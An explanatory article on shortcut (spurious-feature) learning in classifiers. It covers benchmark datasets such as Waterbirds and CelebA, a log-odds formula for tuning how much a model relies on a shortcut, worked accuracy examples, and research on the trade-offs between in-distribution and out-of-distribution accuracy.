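# Controlling how much a classifier relies on shortcuts

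## What shortcuts are and what it means to control them

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. In machine learning, a designer collects examples with their correct labels, picks a family of adjustable functions (usually neural networks), and runs an algorithm that adjusts the parameters until the outputs fit the labels. A shortcut, which many papers call a spurious feature, is a feature of the inputs that is easy to learn and predicts the label in those examples, but whose link with the label can change elsewhere. A classifier that relies on a shortcut does well only while that link holds. Controlling shortcut use means deliberately setting how much the classifier relies on shortcuts, instead of leaving that to the training data.

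Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, grouped many such failures under the name "shortcut learning". A network that seems to recognise cows fails on a cow at the beach because it largely learned to recognise grass. A pneumonia detector did well on X-rays from a number of hospitals but surprisingly poorly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, and to predict pneumonia from that hospital's rate. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) adds image textures, rare words in text and clinical rules of thumb as examples of shortcuts. Agents can also learn shortcuts. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), an agent trained on factual questions that carried a certain formatting tag, and it typically solved them by web search. When the same tag appeared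 on a mathematics problem, the agent searched the web, although the problem called for running code.

### Waterbirds

The usual teaching example is the Waterbirds dataset. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of one photo collection and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. Each image is labeled waterbird (such as gulls, pelicans and mallards) or landbird (all other birds), and the background is either water or land. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, so a classifier can label most training images correctly from the background alone.

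A group is the set of all examples that share one label and one shortcut value. Waterbirds has four, and *ExMap* (2024) gives their sizes in the training set of 4,795 images:

| Group | Training images | Does the background point to the true label? |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | Yes |
| Landbird on water | 184 | No |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | No |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | Yes |

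A bias-only model is a deliberately weak classifier that uses only the shortcut. For example, one that predicts "waterbird" whenever the image contains water, regardless of the bird, is right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training examples, or 95.0%. This is also the agreement rate q, the share of examples in which the shortcut points to the true label.

Standard training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), allows a rule like this. It picks the parameters θ that minimise the average loss, (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ), over the n training examples. The loss ℓ measures how far the output for input xᵢ is from the label yᵢ. The formula does not distinguish birds from backgrounds, so training can use any feature that lowers the average. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) add in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* that ERM prioritises a shortcut when it is strongly correlated with the label and is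 the easier feature to learn. The 240 exceptions in Waterbirds do not necessarily prevent this, since a large network can memorise them.

The bird itself is the core feature here, meaning that its relation to the label stays the same across all the distributions under consideration. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) formalizes this by calling a feature stable if the probability of the label given that feature does not depend on the environment the data came from, and unstable if it does. Which features count as core depends partly on what the designer wants. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that if the task were to sort pictures by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird the spurious one.

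That survey also separates two origins of shortcuts, which matters for controlling them. Some correlations exist in the world. Real waterbirds, for example, spend more time near water. Others come from how someone collected the data, as when a photographer's signature appears on all the waterbird pictures and none of the landbird pictures. A designer has some reason to expect the correlation with water to persist, at least partly, in new data, but much less reason to expect this of the correlation with the signature.

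### Two kinds of data, two kinds of accuracy

In-distribution (ID) data are new examples from the same distribution as the training set, and accuracy on them is called ID accuracy (many papers write i.i.d. accuracy). Out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different distribution, which can differ in many ways, such as a new camera or a new continent. For shortcuts, the relevant difference is in how the shortcut relates to the label.

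It is impossible to tell from ID data alone which rule a classifier has learned. Geirhos and colleagues show this with a toy task of telling stars from moons. A classifier can use shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or location, because in training each kind of object always appeared in its own two corners. All three rules work equally well on ID data. A simple network learned to use location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the objects were moved.

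The Waterbirds test set serves the same purpose as the moved stars. Half of each kind of bird is on water and half on land, so q drops from 0.95 to 0.5 and the background-only rule's accuracy drops from 95% to 50%. Because the test set is balanced this way, the "average accuracy" in Waterbirds papers is usually an estimate of ID accuracy, not the share of correct answers on the test set. Sagawa and colleagues measure accuracy in each group and then weight the groups by their size in the training set, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) does the same.

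Another measure is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any group. The background-only rule misclassifies every waterbird on land and every landbird on water, so its worst-group accuracy is zero. Trained networks can come close to this. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026), models given standard training on strongly correlated data were nearly perfect on the majority groups and failed almost completely on the minority ones.

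Worst-group accuracy is more than a fairness statistic. Suppose the future data will be some mixture of the same four groups, in unknown proportions. Accuracy on any mixture is a weighted average of the four group accuracies, so it can never fall below the lowest of them, and a mixture made up entirely of the worst group reaches that floor exactly. Sagawa and colleagues use this argument to replace "the worst case over all mixtures" with "the worst group". The guarantee lapses if the groups themselves change, for example if a different set of species makes up the waterbirds on land. (Measures beyond these two belong with the question of how to test a control.)

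### The other recurring datasets

CelebA holds about 200,000 photographs of some 10,000 people, each labelled yes or no for 40 facial attributes, according to *A Jointly Learned Deep Architecture for Facial Attribute Analysis and Face Detection* (2017). Sagawa and colleagues use hair colour, blond or dark, as the label and gender as the shortcut. Blond men are the rare group, with 1,387 of 162,770 training images. Researchers still use CelebA to study shortcuts. For example, *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) audits vision models on both CelebA and Waterbirds.

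MultiNLI is a text dataset. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, assembled 433,000 examples from ten genres of written and spoken English, and the task is to decide whether a first sentence entails a second, contradicts it, or does neither. One of its shortcuts is word overlap: when every word of the second sentence already occurs in the first, "entailment" is usually correct. (Negation words, which go with contradiction, are another, and Sagawa and colleagues build their MultiNLI groups on those.)

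HANS is the challenge set for the overlap shortcut. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 full-overlap cases in the MultiNLI training data that support the rule and 261 that contradict it, an agreement rate of about 0.89. They then generated 30,000 new pairs from templates, 10,000 for each of three versions of the rule. The rule is right for half of these pairs and wrong for the rest, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor", which does not entail "The doctor paid the actor". HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so a MultiNLI classifier's "neutral" and "contradiction" both count as non-entailment.

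### The control problem

If fog hides a bird's shape in a photograph with a water background, the best label depends on the collection the photograph comes from, which can't be determined from the photograph alone. In the Waterbirds training set, 1,057 of the 1,241 images with water backgrounds show a waterbird, so if the photograph comes from a similar collection, "waterbird" is right with 85% probability. In a collection with the same share of waterbirds (23%) but no link between bird and background, that probability falls to 23%, and "landbird" is the better answer. If the link is reversed, so that 95% of each kind of bird appears on the wrong background, a land background instead indicates a waterbird with 85% probability.

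Shortcuts matter little for a sharp picture of a pelican, but they are useful when the input is ambiguous. *Beyond Invariance* (Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2022) argues this with a medical comparison. A doctor who reads a positive test considers how common the disease is among patients of that background, because when a disease is rare, most positive results are false alarms even if the test is accurate.

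Let c be the reliance setting. At c = 1 the classifier uses the shortcut as it did in training, at c = 0 it ignores the shortcut, and at negative values it treats the shortcut as evidence against the class it indicated in training. Debiasing is any method that reduces the reliance, and controllable debiasing lets someone choose by how much. The control problem is to choose c so that the classifier has high accuracy on the data it will be used on. How well someone can choose c depends on what they know about those data.

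**The test correlation is known.** A hospital may have records of how often a disease occurs in each of its patient groups, even though the classifier comes from another hospital. This is the comfortable case, and the calculation is short. Write y for the label and z for the shortcut value. Sun and colleagues train a model to give a probability for every pair (y, z), then correct it:

p_test(y, z | x) ∝ p_train(y, z | x) × p_test(y, z) / p_train(y, z)

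The formula divides the model's probability that image x shows, say, a waterbird on water by the share of such images in training, then multiplies by their share in the new data. Summing over the backgrounds gives the probability of each bird. For the foggy photograph, this changes 85% to 23%, the correct value. The known proportions determine c, so it doesn't have to be guessed. The method needs a model with trustworthy probabilities and training data that record the shortcut. It also assumes that images within a group look the same in the training and new data, and that only the proportions of the groups differ.

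**Only unlabelled test data are available.** We have the new photographs but don't know which birds they show. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) calls this setting domain adaptation. Counting backgrounds is not enough to recover q. If half the birds are waterbirds and half the backgrounds are water, the link between bird and background could be perfect, absent or perfectly reversed. Estimating how often they agree requires a second source of information about the label, such as a classifier that uses only the bird. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* proves that such an estimate can succeed under the assumption that, among examples with the same label in the same environment, the core feature and the shortcut vary independently. Sun and colleagues rely instead on their assumption that the groups look the same.

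Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz write that without any data from the test domain, a designer has to assume that something stays constant between training and test. Choosing the finished model that scores best on held-out training data also assumes that the test data will resemble the training data.

Researchers can easily leave this situation without noticing. Honda, Oka and colleagues (2024) object in *Not Eliminate but Aggregate* that many debiasing methods tune their strength on OOD validation data with the same distribution as the test data, which amounts to knowing the test distribution in advance. Tuning on the Waterbirds validation set has this problem, since that set is balanced like the test set. Sagawa and colleagues chose that design to make comparisons between methods stable, and they warn that a validation set in an ordinary application would be as skewed as the training set.

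A designer with no test data can guard against the worst mixture of groups or assign rough probabilities to the possible values of q. If the distribution of inputs within each group stays the same, the proportions of the two labels don't change, and q is the same for both labels, then the accuracy of any fixed classifier is a linear function of q. To choose the fixed classifier with the highest expected accuracy, the designer then needs only the expected value of q, not its full distribution.

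### Keeping and removing are both bets

Much of the field has worked with two fixed policies, which *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* describes as using all features to improve average performance and using only stable features to improve worst-case performance. Standard training follows the first by default. The second is more cautious about the worst case, but both policies make assumptions about the data the classifier will encounter in the future.

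ColorMNIST is a dataset of handwritten digits coloured red or green, and the task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. A quarter of the labels are flipped at random, so shape gives the right answer 75% of the time in every environment. Colour gives the right answer with a frequency, q, that varies between environments. When shape and colour disagree, a classifier should follow colour if q is above 0.75 and shape if q is between 0.25 and 0.75. If q is below 0.25, it should predict the opposite of what colour suggests, which is right more than 75% of the time. Whether a designer should keep the shortcut or remove it therefore depends on whether they expect q to be above 0.75 or between 0.25 and 0.75.

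Removing a shortcut limits how badly a classifier can do. On ColorMNIST, a classifier that uses shape scores 75% however the colours change, whereas one that uses colour can fall to zero. That may be reason enough to remove the shortcut if the designer doesn't know how the data will change and must avoid a disaster. But the limit holds only if the core feature really is stable, which is true there by construction and a judgement call nearly everywhere else. Removal also lowers accuracy whenever the data turn out not to have changed (the next section covers by how much). Honda and colleagues point out that the extreme shifts in challenge sets do not always occur after deployment. For example, most ducks in nature photographs will still be on water.

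Sun and colleagues acknowledge that some uses of a shortcut are problematic or even forbidden on grounds of equal treatment, even if they would improve performance. If the shortcut is a patient's ethnicity or an applicant's gender, a law or policy may require c to be zero, whatever the value of q.

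## Why ignoring a shortcut costs accuracy when nothing has changed

While the shortcut's link with the label holds, the accuracy lost by ignoring it depends on how reliable the shortcut is and how clear the core feature is. Under one assumption, a short formula gives this loss and the best reliance setting c for any new data.

### The log-odds formula

The log-odds of a label with probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). They are zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below. Write Y for the label (1 or 0), s for the shortcut value, and "core" for the core content of the input. Bayes' rule gives

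P(Y=1 | core, s) / P(Y=0 | core, s) = [P(Y=1) / P(Y=0)] × [P(core, s | Y=1) / P(core, s | Y=0)]

Now assume that core and s are independent given the label. Among waterbirds, for example, the look of the bird then has nothing to do with the background behind it, and the same holds among landbirds. The last ratio splits into one ratio for the core and one for s. Multiplying the core ratio by the class proportions gives the odds based on the core alone, so after taking logarithms

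log-odds(Y=1 | core, s) = log-odds(Y=1 | core) + λ(s), where λ(s) = ln[P(s | Y=1) / P(s | Y=0)]

If a trained model outputs the correct probabilities for its training distribution, its log-odds equal this sum. The shortcut shifts them by an amount that depends on the background, not the bird. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) states the formula in this form. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* proves an equivalent version, which adds the log-odds from the core alone and from the shortcut alone, then subtracts the log-odds of the label's overall frequency, which would otherwise be counted twice.

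We can check this with the foggy photograph from the previous section. Fog hides the bird, so the core log-odds depend only on the class proportions. With 23% waterbirds, they are −1.20. A water background is 19 times as common among waterbirds as among landbirds, so λ(water) = ln 19 = 2.94. The sum is 1.75, which gives a probability of 85%, the same as before.

We can control how much the classifier relies on the shortcut by multiplying λ(s) by c. For the foggy photograph, c = 1 gives a probability of 85%, c = 0.5 gives 57%, and c = 0 gives 23%.

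*Generative multitask learning mitigates target-causing confounding* (Makino, Geras and Cho, 2022) proposes a very similar control. One of its examples uses indoor photographs labelled for hats and scarves. People wear both in winter, so a scarf predicts a hat until the season changes. The method divides the model's output for each label combination by that combination's training frequency raised to a power α between 0 and 1. When the two classes are equally common and the shortcut is equally reliable in both, this is equivalent to setting c = 1 − α. Otherwise, it also changes the class proportions. At α = 1, it treats all combinations as equally common, so the foggy photograph would come out at 50% instead of 23%.

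### The best setting for a given agreement rate

Suppose there are two shortcut values and two equally common classes, and the shortcut points to the true label at the same rate q in each class. Then λ(s) is ln(q/(1 − q)) when the shortcut points to class 1, and minus that when it points to class 0. New data with a different q call for a term of the same form with a different size. The best c is the factor that turns the training term into the new one:

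c* = ln(q/(1 − q)) / ln(q_train/(1 − q_train))

With this c, the model reproduces the true probability of each label in the new data. Choosing the more probable label for every input therefore gives the highest expected accuracy possible for any classifier that sees the same core feature and shortcut. This assumes that the core feature and the class proportions stay as they were in training.

With a training rate of 0.9, the best c is 0.63 at q = 0.8, 0.39 at q = 0.7, zero at q = 0.5 and −1 at q = 0.1. If the shortcut becomes more reliable than it was in training, the best c is above 1; at q = 0.95, for example, it is 1.34. A single number is enough here only because the example is symmetric. If the shortcut has three values, or is more reliable in one class than in the other, the new λ values may not all be the same multiple of the old ones, and the designer would then have to replace them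 one by one.

### A worked example

Suppose the labels +1 and −1 are equally common. The core feature x is normally distributed, with the label as its mean and a variance of 1. The shortcut s is also +1 or −1, and it matches the label in 90% of training examples.

The core log-odds are 2x, and the shortcut adds ln 9 = 2.197 or subtracts it. The classifier predicts +1 when 2x + 2.197cs is positive, which means when x is above −1.0986cs. Its accuracy at agreement rate q is

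qΦ(1 + 1.0986c) + (1 − q)Φ(1 − 1.0986c)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. The first term covers the examples in which the shortcut matches the label, and the second term covers the rest.

| Reliance setting | q = 0.9 (as in training) | q = 0.5 (no link) | q = 0.1 (reversed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | 93.0% | 72.1% | 51.3% |
| c = 0.5 | 91.3% | 80.7% | 70.0% |
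| c = 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| c = −1 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 93.0% |

If nothing changes, ignoring the shortcut lowers accuracy by 8.9 percentage points, all of it on ambiguous inputs. The classifiers with c = 1 and c = 0 give different answers only when x and s point to different labels and x is within 1.0986 of zero. At q = 0.9, this happens in 16.5% of examples. Disagreements where the shortcut is right make up 12.7% of all examples, and those where the core feature is right make up 3.8%, a difference of 8.9 points. At q = 0.5, these shares are 7.0% and 19.0%, so the classifier that uses the shortcut is 12 points less accurate.

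Ignoring the shortcut loses less accuracy when the core feature is clearer. If the core feature's means are +2 and −2 instead of +1 and −1, a classifier that ignores the shortcut scores 97.7% and one that uses it fully scores 98.8% at q = 0.9.

Using the shortcut fully is more accurate than ignoring it only when q is above about 0.73. A designer who expects q to be 0.73 would do better with c = 0.45, which scores 86.8% there, while full use and no use both score 84.1%.

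Intermediate settings are also a good choice when q might change. Moving from c = 1 to c = 0.5 lowers accuracy by 1.7 points if q stays at 0.9, but raises it by 8.6 points if the link disappears and by almost 19 if it reverses. At q = 0.9, accuracy falls slowly at first because c = 1 is the best setting for the training distribution, and the accuracy curve is almost flat near its maximum. If the designer thinks q = 0.9 and q = 0.5 are equally likely, the expected q is 0.7, for which the formula gives c = 0.39. This setting has an expected accuracy of 86.1%, compared with 82.6% for full use of the shortcut and 84.1% for none.

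Makino and colleagues suggest that a designer who knows nothing about the test data reduce reliance on the shortcut until accuracy on held-out training data has fallen by the largest acceptable amount. In this example, accepting a loss of two points would allow c to go down to about 0.47. This rule limits the loss of accuracy if nothing changes, but it doesn't help the designer judge whether a change is likely. Makino and colleagues call α an assumption about the test data, which a designer cannot tune in the usual way.

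Control is this gradual only because x varies in strength from one input to the next. In ColorMNIST, the dataset of coloured digits, shape is instead right 75% of the time for every digit, so a classifier that reads digits perfectly has core log-odds of either +1.10 or −1.10. If the training rate for colour is 0.9, λ is ±2.20. The classifier then follows colour when colour and shape disagree if c is above 0.5, and follows shape if c is between −0.5 and 0.5. The probabilities change smoothly with c, but the predicted labels change only at c = −0.5 and c = 0.5.

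### The same pattern in trained networks

Sun and colleagues measured these curves on real classifiers. They trained on data with a strong link between label and shortcut, then tested on 21 distributions that ran in equal steps from a perfect link to a perfectly reversed one. One task used coloured digits, and the other was to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the shortcut. Sex is easier to predict from these X-rays than effusion is, with simple classifiers scoring 0.973 for sex and 0.861 for effusion on AUC, the probability that a random positive example receives a higher score than a random negative one.

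On both tasks, the AUC of standard training fell steadily as the link weakened and reversed. Models that aimed to ignore the shortcut had nearly the same AUC on every test distribution. A third kind of model, which adjusted its use of the shortcut to each test distribution, had a U-shaped curve. On the coloured digits, that curve touched the flat line where label and colour had no link and lay above it everywhere else. The worked example has the same shape if c always takes its best value: accuracy is 84.1% at q = 0.5 and rises in both directions. (The adjusted models had to estimate the new proportions from unlabelled test data, which a later section covers.)

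*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* reports accuracy on ColorMNIST when the link between colour and label is reversed. Standard training scored 27.9%, a method designed to ignore colour scored 69.7%, and a network trained on labelled examples from the reversed data scored 89.9%. Ignoring colour therefore avoids most of the loss in accuracy, but a classifier could gain about 20 more points by using the reversed link.

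### What breaks the formula

The formula fails when the core feature and the shortcut are entangled, meaning not independent given the label. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* gives an extreme case. Let the core feature and the shortcut be two independent fair coins, and let the label be 1 when exactly one of them shows heads. The two coins together determine the label, but each coin alone gives no information about it, so the core log-odds and λ(s) are both zero, and their sum is zero for every value of c.

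Sun and colleagues describe another case, in which the input is a single bit that equals 1 if the label or the shortcut (or both) equals 1. When the bit is 1, the input doesn't show whether the label, the shortcut or both made it 1, so there is no core term to isolate. They argue that this is less of a problem for rich inputs such as images or long texts, where the label and the shortcut usually leave separate traces. That is plausible for birds pasted onto backgrounds but less obvious for real photographs, where birds on water may be further from the camera, and so harder to identify, than birds on land.

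A method built on the independence assumption can still be accurate when the assumption is mildly violated. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* reports a synthetic test in which the core feature directly influences the shortcut. Such a method still reached 88.6% accuracy, close to the 90% that the best use of the shortcut allows. One explanation the paper offers is that the two features were only weakly entangled in the test data.

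The formula also works only if the model has learned the core signal. Sun and colleagues warn that a model that overfits to the shortcut during training will not learn robust features, which makes it hard to adapt afterwards. In the worked example, a network that learned only s would score 90% on training-like data, close to the ideal 93%. At c = 0, it would have no signal left to use and would score 50% instead of 84.1%.

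A network that has learned the core feature but gives it too little weight is easier to repair. If its core log-odds are x where they should be 2x, it scores 91.1% at q = 0.9 with the full shortcut term, and halving that term restores accuracy to 93.0%. Accuracy depends on the size of the shortcut term relative to the core term. The same c can therefore affect two networks differently unless their probabilities are calibrated, so that, for example, labels predicted with 80% probability are right about 80% of the time.

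### A cost that can remain on balanced data

If q is 0.5, λ(s) is zero, and by the formula ignoring the shortcut does not reduce accuracy. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, found a separate loss of accuracy that can occur even then, when there are too few training examples to determine the model's weights.

Khani and Liang analysed linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class, under conditions that should favour removing the shortcut. The core features z determine the target y exactly. The shortcut s is a weighted sum of those same features, so it adds no information. The model is overparameterised: it has more weights than training examples, so many choices of weights fit the training data perfectly. They assume that training selects the choice with the smallest sum of squared weights, in line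 with earlier results on gradient descent, the usual training algorithm.

Their simplest example has two core features and one training example. The target is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ and the shortcut is s = z₁ + αz₂ (this α is unrelated to the one above). The training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2, and a model can't learn the effect of z₂ on y from it.

- Without the shortcut, the smallest weights that fit are 2 for z₁ and 0 for z₂.
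- With the shortcut, the model can split the work and give weight 1 to z₁ and weight 1 to s. The sum of squares falls from 4 to 2.

Since s contains αz₂, the second model in effect predicts 2z₁ + αz₂. The true weight of z₂ is 2. If α is between 0 and 4, it is closer to 2 than 0 is, so removing the shortcut increases the error. Outside that range, removing it reduces the error.

The general result has the same logic. Let w be the weight that the model gives to the shortcut. Let u_s and u_y be the parts of the shortcut and the target that come from directions of z missing from the training data. Then

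error with the shortcut − error without it = w² E[u_s²] − 2w E[u_s u_y]

where E is the average over the test data. Using the shortcut helps when w has the same sign as E[u_s u_y] and isn't too large. In other words, it helps if the shortcut and the target are related in the unseen directions much as they are in the seen ones. Different groups vary along different unseen directions, so removal can help one group and harm another.

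Balancing the data does not settle the matter, because the condition depends on the core features as well as on s and y. One of Khani and Liang's examples has four core features, with y = z₁ + z₃ and s = z₁ + z₂ − z₃ − z₄. The two training examples are (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0). Both have s = 1, while y is 1 in the first and 0 in the second, so s gives no information about y. The model with the shortcut still gives it a weight of 1/3, because that makes the weights smaller overall. Two test inputs with identical s and y then lead to opposite conclusions (the first is theirs, and the second is easy to construct):

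| Test input | s | True y | Prediction without the shortcut | Prediction with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1/3 |
| (0, −2, 1, −4) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Khani and Liang prove that, unless s is proportional to y, no condition on the values of s and y alone can guarantee that removing the shortcut helps or that it hurts.

### The experiments

They then compared classifiers with and without the shortcut on three datasets. For CelebA, the label was whether the person wears lipstick and the shortcut was whether they wear earrings. They trained two versions of a small two-layer network on 1,000 labelled photographs. One received the photograph plus a separate input for earrings, and the other received only the photograph. The last column of the table shows the remedy described below.

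| CelebA group | Share of data | With the shortcut | Without it | Without it, after self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |

Removal lowered average accuracy by one point, but it raised accuracy by 26 points in the smallest group and lowered it by 11 points among people who wear both.

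The toxic-comment experiment used Wikipedia comments that contain one of 17 identity terms, such as "gay" or "Chinese", with 500 labelled examples for training. Replacing the terms with a neutral token reduced accuracy from 90.1% to 89.0%. It also made the classifier treat the terms more alike. The largest accuracy gap between two identity terms fell from 70.1 to 28.4 points among toxic comments and from 20.5 to 1.8 points among non-toxic ones. Accuracy changed most for comments containing "gay", rising by 19 points on the non-toxic ones and falling by 40 on the toxic ones.

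The third dataset consists of pairs of handwritten digits. The label is the left digit, and the right digit belongs to the same class 90% of the time. Accuracy was 92.7% with a separate input for the right digit's label and 92.1% without it. The gap shrank as the training set grew, which fits the explanation that the loss of accuracy comes from directions missing from a small sample.

These experiments are weaker evidence for the claim about balanced data than the proofs are. Earrings and lipstick agree in 68% of the CelebA examples and the two digits agree in 90% of the pairs, so the ordinary log-odds penalty could explain some or all of the drop. The earrings also remain visible in the photographs, so the "without" model could still learn from them even though it no longer had their label.

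Removing one shortcut can also increase reliance on another. In a linear example with two shortcuts, each had a weight of 2/3, and removing one raised the other's weight to 1. In CelebA, hair colour was a second shortcut. When Khani and Liang removed it and kept earrings, accuracy on people who wear only earrings fell from 37.0% to 33.3%. A designer who sets c to zero for one shortcut therefore needs to check whether the classifier now relies more on the others.

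### Robust self-training

Khani and Liang's remedy is to train a model on the labelled data, shortcut included, and use it to predict labels for a much larger unlabelled set. A second model, which doesn't receive the shortcut, then trains on the true and predicted labels together. In the linear case, with enough varied unlabelled examples, the second model makes exactly the same predictions as the first. In the two-feature example, its weights would be 2 and α, with no weight on s.

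Self-training removes the dependence on the separate shortcut input, so a wrong or missing value no longer matters, but it does not remove what the first model inferred from the shortcut. In the linear theory, the second model repeats the first model's errors wherever α was a bad guess. In practice, the results were better. On CelebA, self-training recovered most of the lost average accuracy and kept nearly all of the gain for people who wear only earrings.

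On toxic comments it recovered about half of the loss, reaching 89.6%. Khani and Liang attribute part of the remaining drop to comments that are toxic with one identity term and harmless with another. In these comments the term changes the meaning of the rest, which is the entangled case again, so unlabelled data cannot make up for removing it. They also found bias in the labels. Annotators had marked "username is gay" as toxic, so some of the accuracy lost by removing the terms had come from matching biased labels.

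## When the two kinds of accuracy conflict in practice

In the previous section's worked example, using the shortcut raised ID accuracy but lowered accuracy on data with no link between shortcut and label. But comparisons of real classifiers often show that models with higher ID accuracy also have higher OOD accuracy. Researchers disagree about whether this means that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice or that the usual tests fail to detect them.

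### Evidence that the two rise together

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. They tested each model on fresh data from its training distribution and on data from a shifted distribution (out-of-distribution, or OOD), then plotted the two accuracies against each other. Both axes used the probit scale (the inverse of Φ), which stretches the regions near 0% and 100%. On many shifts, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. R² in the table is the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line accounts for.

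| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, ten classes) | CIFAR-10.2, a new collection made in a similar way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet (a large photo collection) | ImageNet-V2, likewise | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW (satellite images, 2002–2013) | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras), networks pretrained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
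| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

The models usually lost accuracy on the shifted data, but their ranking stayed the same. On CIFAR-10, changing a model's size, its training time or the amount of training data moved it along the line relating ID accuracy to accuracy on the shifted data. Someone choosing between two ordinary models for data like these can reasonably pick the one with the higher ID accuracy.

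Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. One was Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for tumour detection, where the OOD images come from a hospital not in the training set. Models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on these images.

They explain the straight lines with a simple model. Each class is a Gaussian cloud, centred at μ or −μ, with variance σ² in every direction. The shift multiplies the centre by α, moves it a distance β in some direction Δ, and multiplies the spread by γ. For a linear classifier with weights θ, it follows that

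Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + (β/γσ) cos(θ, Δ)

The first term gives the straight line, and the second depends on the angle between the classifier's weights and the direction of the shift. Miller and colleagues assume that Δ is random and independent of the classifier. In d dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two such directions is typically about 1/√d, so with thousands of dimensions the second term almost vanishes.

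A change in a shortcut violates this assumption. If the link reverses, Δ points against a feature that classifiers learned to use. Classifiers that rely more on that feature then have more negative cosines. Miller and colleagues say the relation can become highly non-linear if an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction. A reversed shortcut can have a similar effect without an adversary.

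### Evidence that they can move in opposite directions

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) examined Camelyon17 more closely in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They took ten networks that differed only in the random seed of their original training, froze each one, and retrained its last layer from ten random starting points for one to ten epochs (passes through the training data). This gave 1,000 classifiers with standard training. They made another 24,000 with a method that trains 24 last layers at once and penalises them for responding to the same features.

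In nearly all of the ten networks, the standard classifiers with higher ID accuracy had lower accuracy at the new hospital. The differences in ID accuracy were small, and some of the patterns are visible only in enlarged plots. The other classifiers covered a wider range and made the pattern clearer. In some networks, OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy and then fell.

Teney and colleagues made this pattern disappear by keeping only the standard classifiers trained for ten epochs and putting all ten networks in one plot. The points then formed a vertical line, with nearly equal ID accuracies and very different OOD accuracies. Florian Wenzel and colleagues had reported the same vertical pattern in a large 2022 study and found no trade-off on any dataset. When networks are pooled, the differences between them hide the trend within each one, and a fixed training time removes much of the variation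 that produces the trend. Comparing many architectures may not help, since different architectures can learn similar features. Studies that keep only the models with the best ID accuracy discard all the evidence of the trend.

They then tested five more datasets with ordinary training methods, ten seeds each, and recorded both accuracies after every epoch. The results were mixed:

- On Waterbirds and on a set of research abstracts sorted by subject, where the OOD abstracts come from a different period, there was a clear trade-off.
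- On CivilComments, a set of internet comments labelled toxic or not, with mentions of demographic groups as the shortcut, the trade-off was pronounced when the whole network was trained and minimal when only the last layer was.
- On yearbook portraits, the two accuracies mostly rose together, with a small trade-off among the best models.
- On hospital readmissions, they rose together almost throughout.

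Waterbirds and CivilComments are weaker evidence about how common the conflict is, because researchers use them for their known shortcuts and measure OOD performance on both by worst-group accuracy. Teney and colleagues say it is hard to estimate how often inverse correlations occur. They also note that the best methods on Camelyon17, which use extra knowledge about the task, exceed both the highest ID accuracy and the highest OOD accuracy in the paper's plots. So the trade-off holds among models of the same family trained in the same way, and a better method can improve both kinds of accuracy.

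The worked example can reproduce both findings. Suppose one network extracts the core feature as before, with means of ±1, and a better network extracts it twice as clearly, with means of ±2. The shortcut is right in 90% of training examples.

| Network | Use of the shortcut | ID accuracy (q = 0.9) | OOD accuracy (q = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | None (c = 0) | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Weaker | Full (c = 1) | 93.0% | 72.1% |
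| Better | None (c = 0) | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Better | Full (c = 1) | 98.8% | 96.1% |

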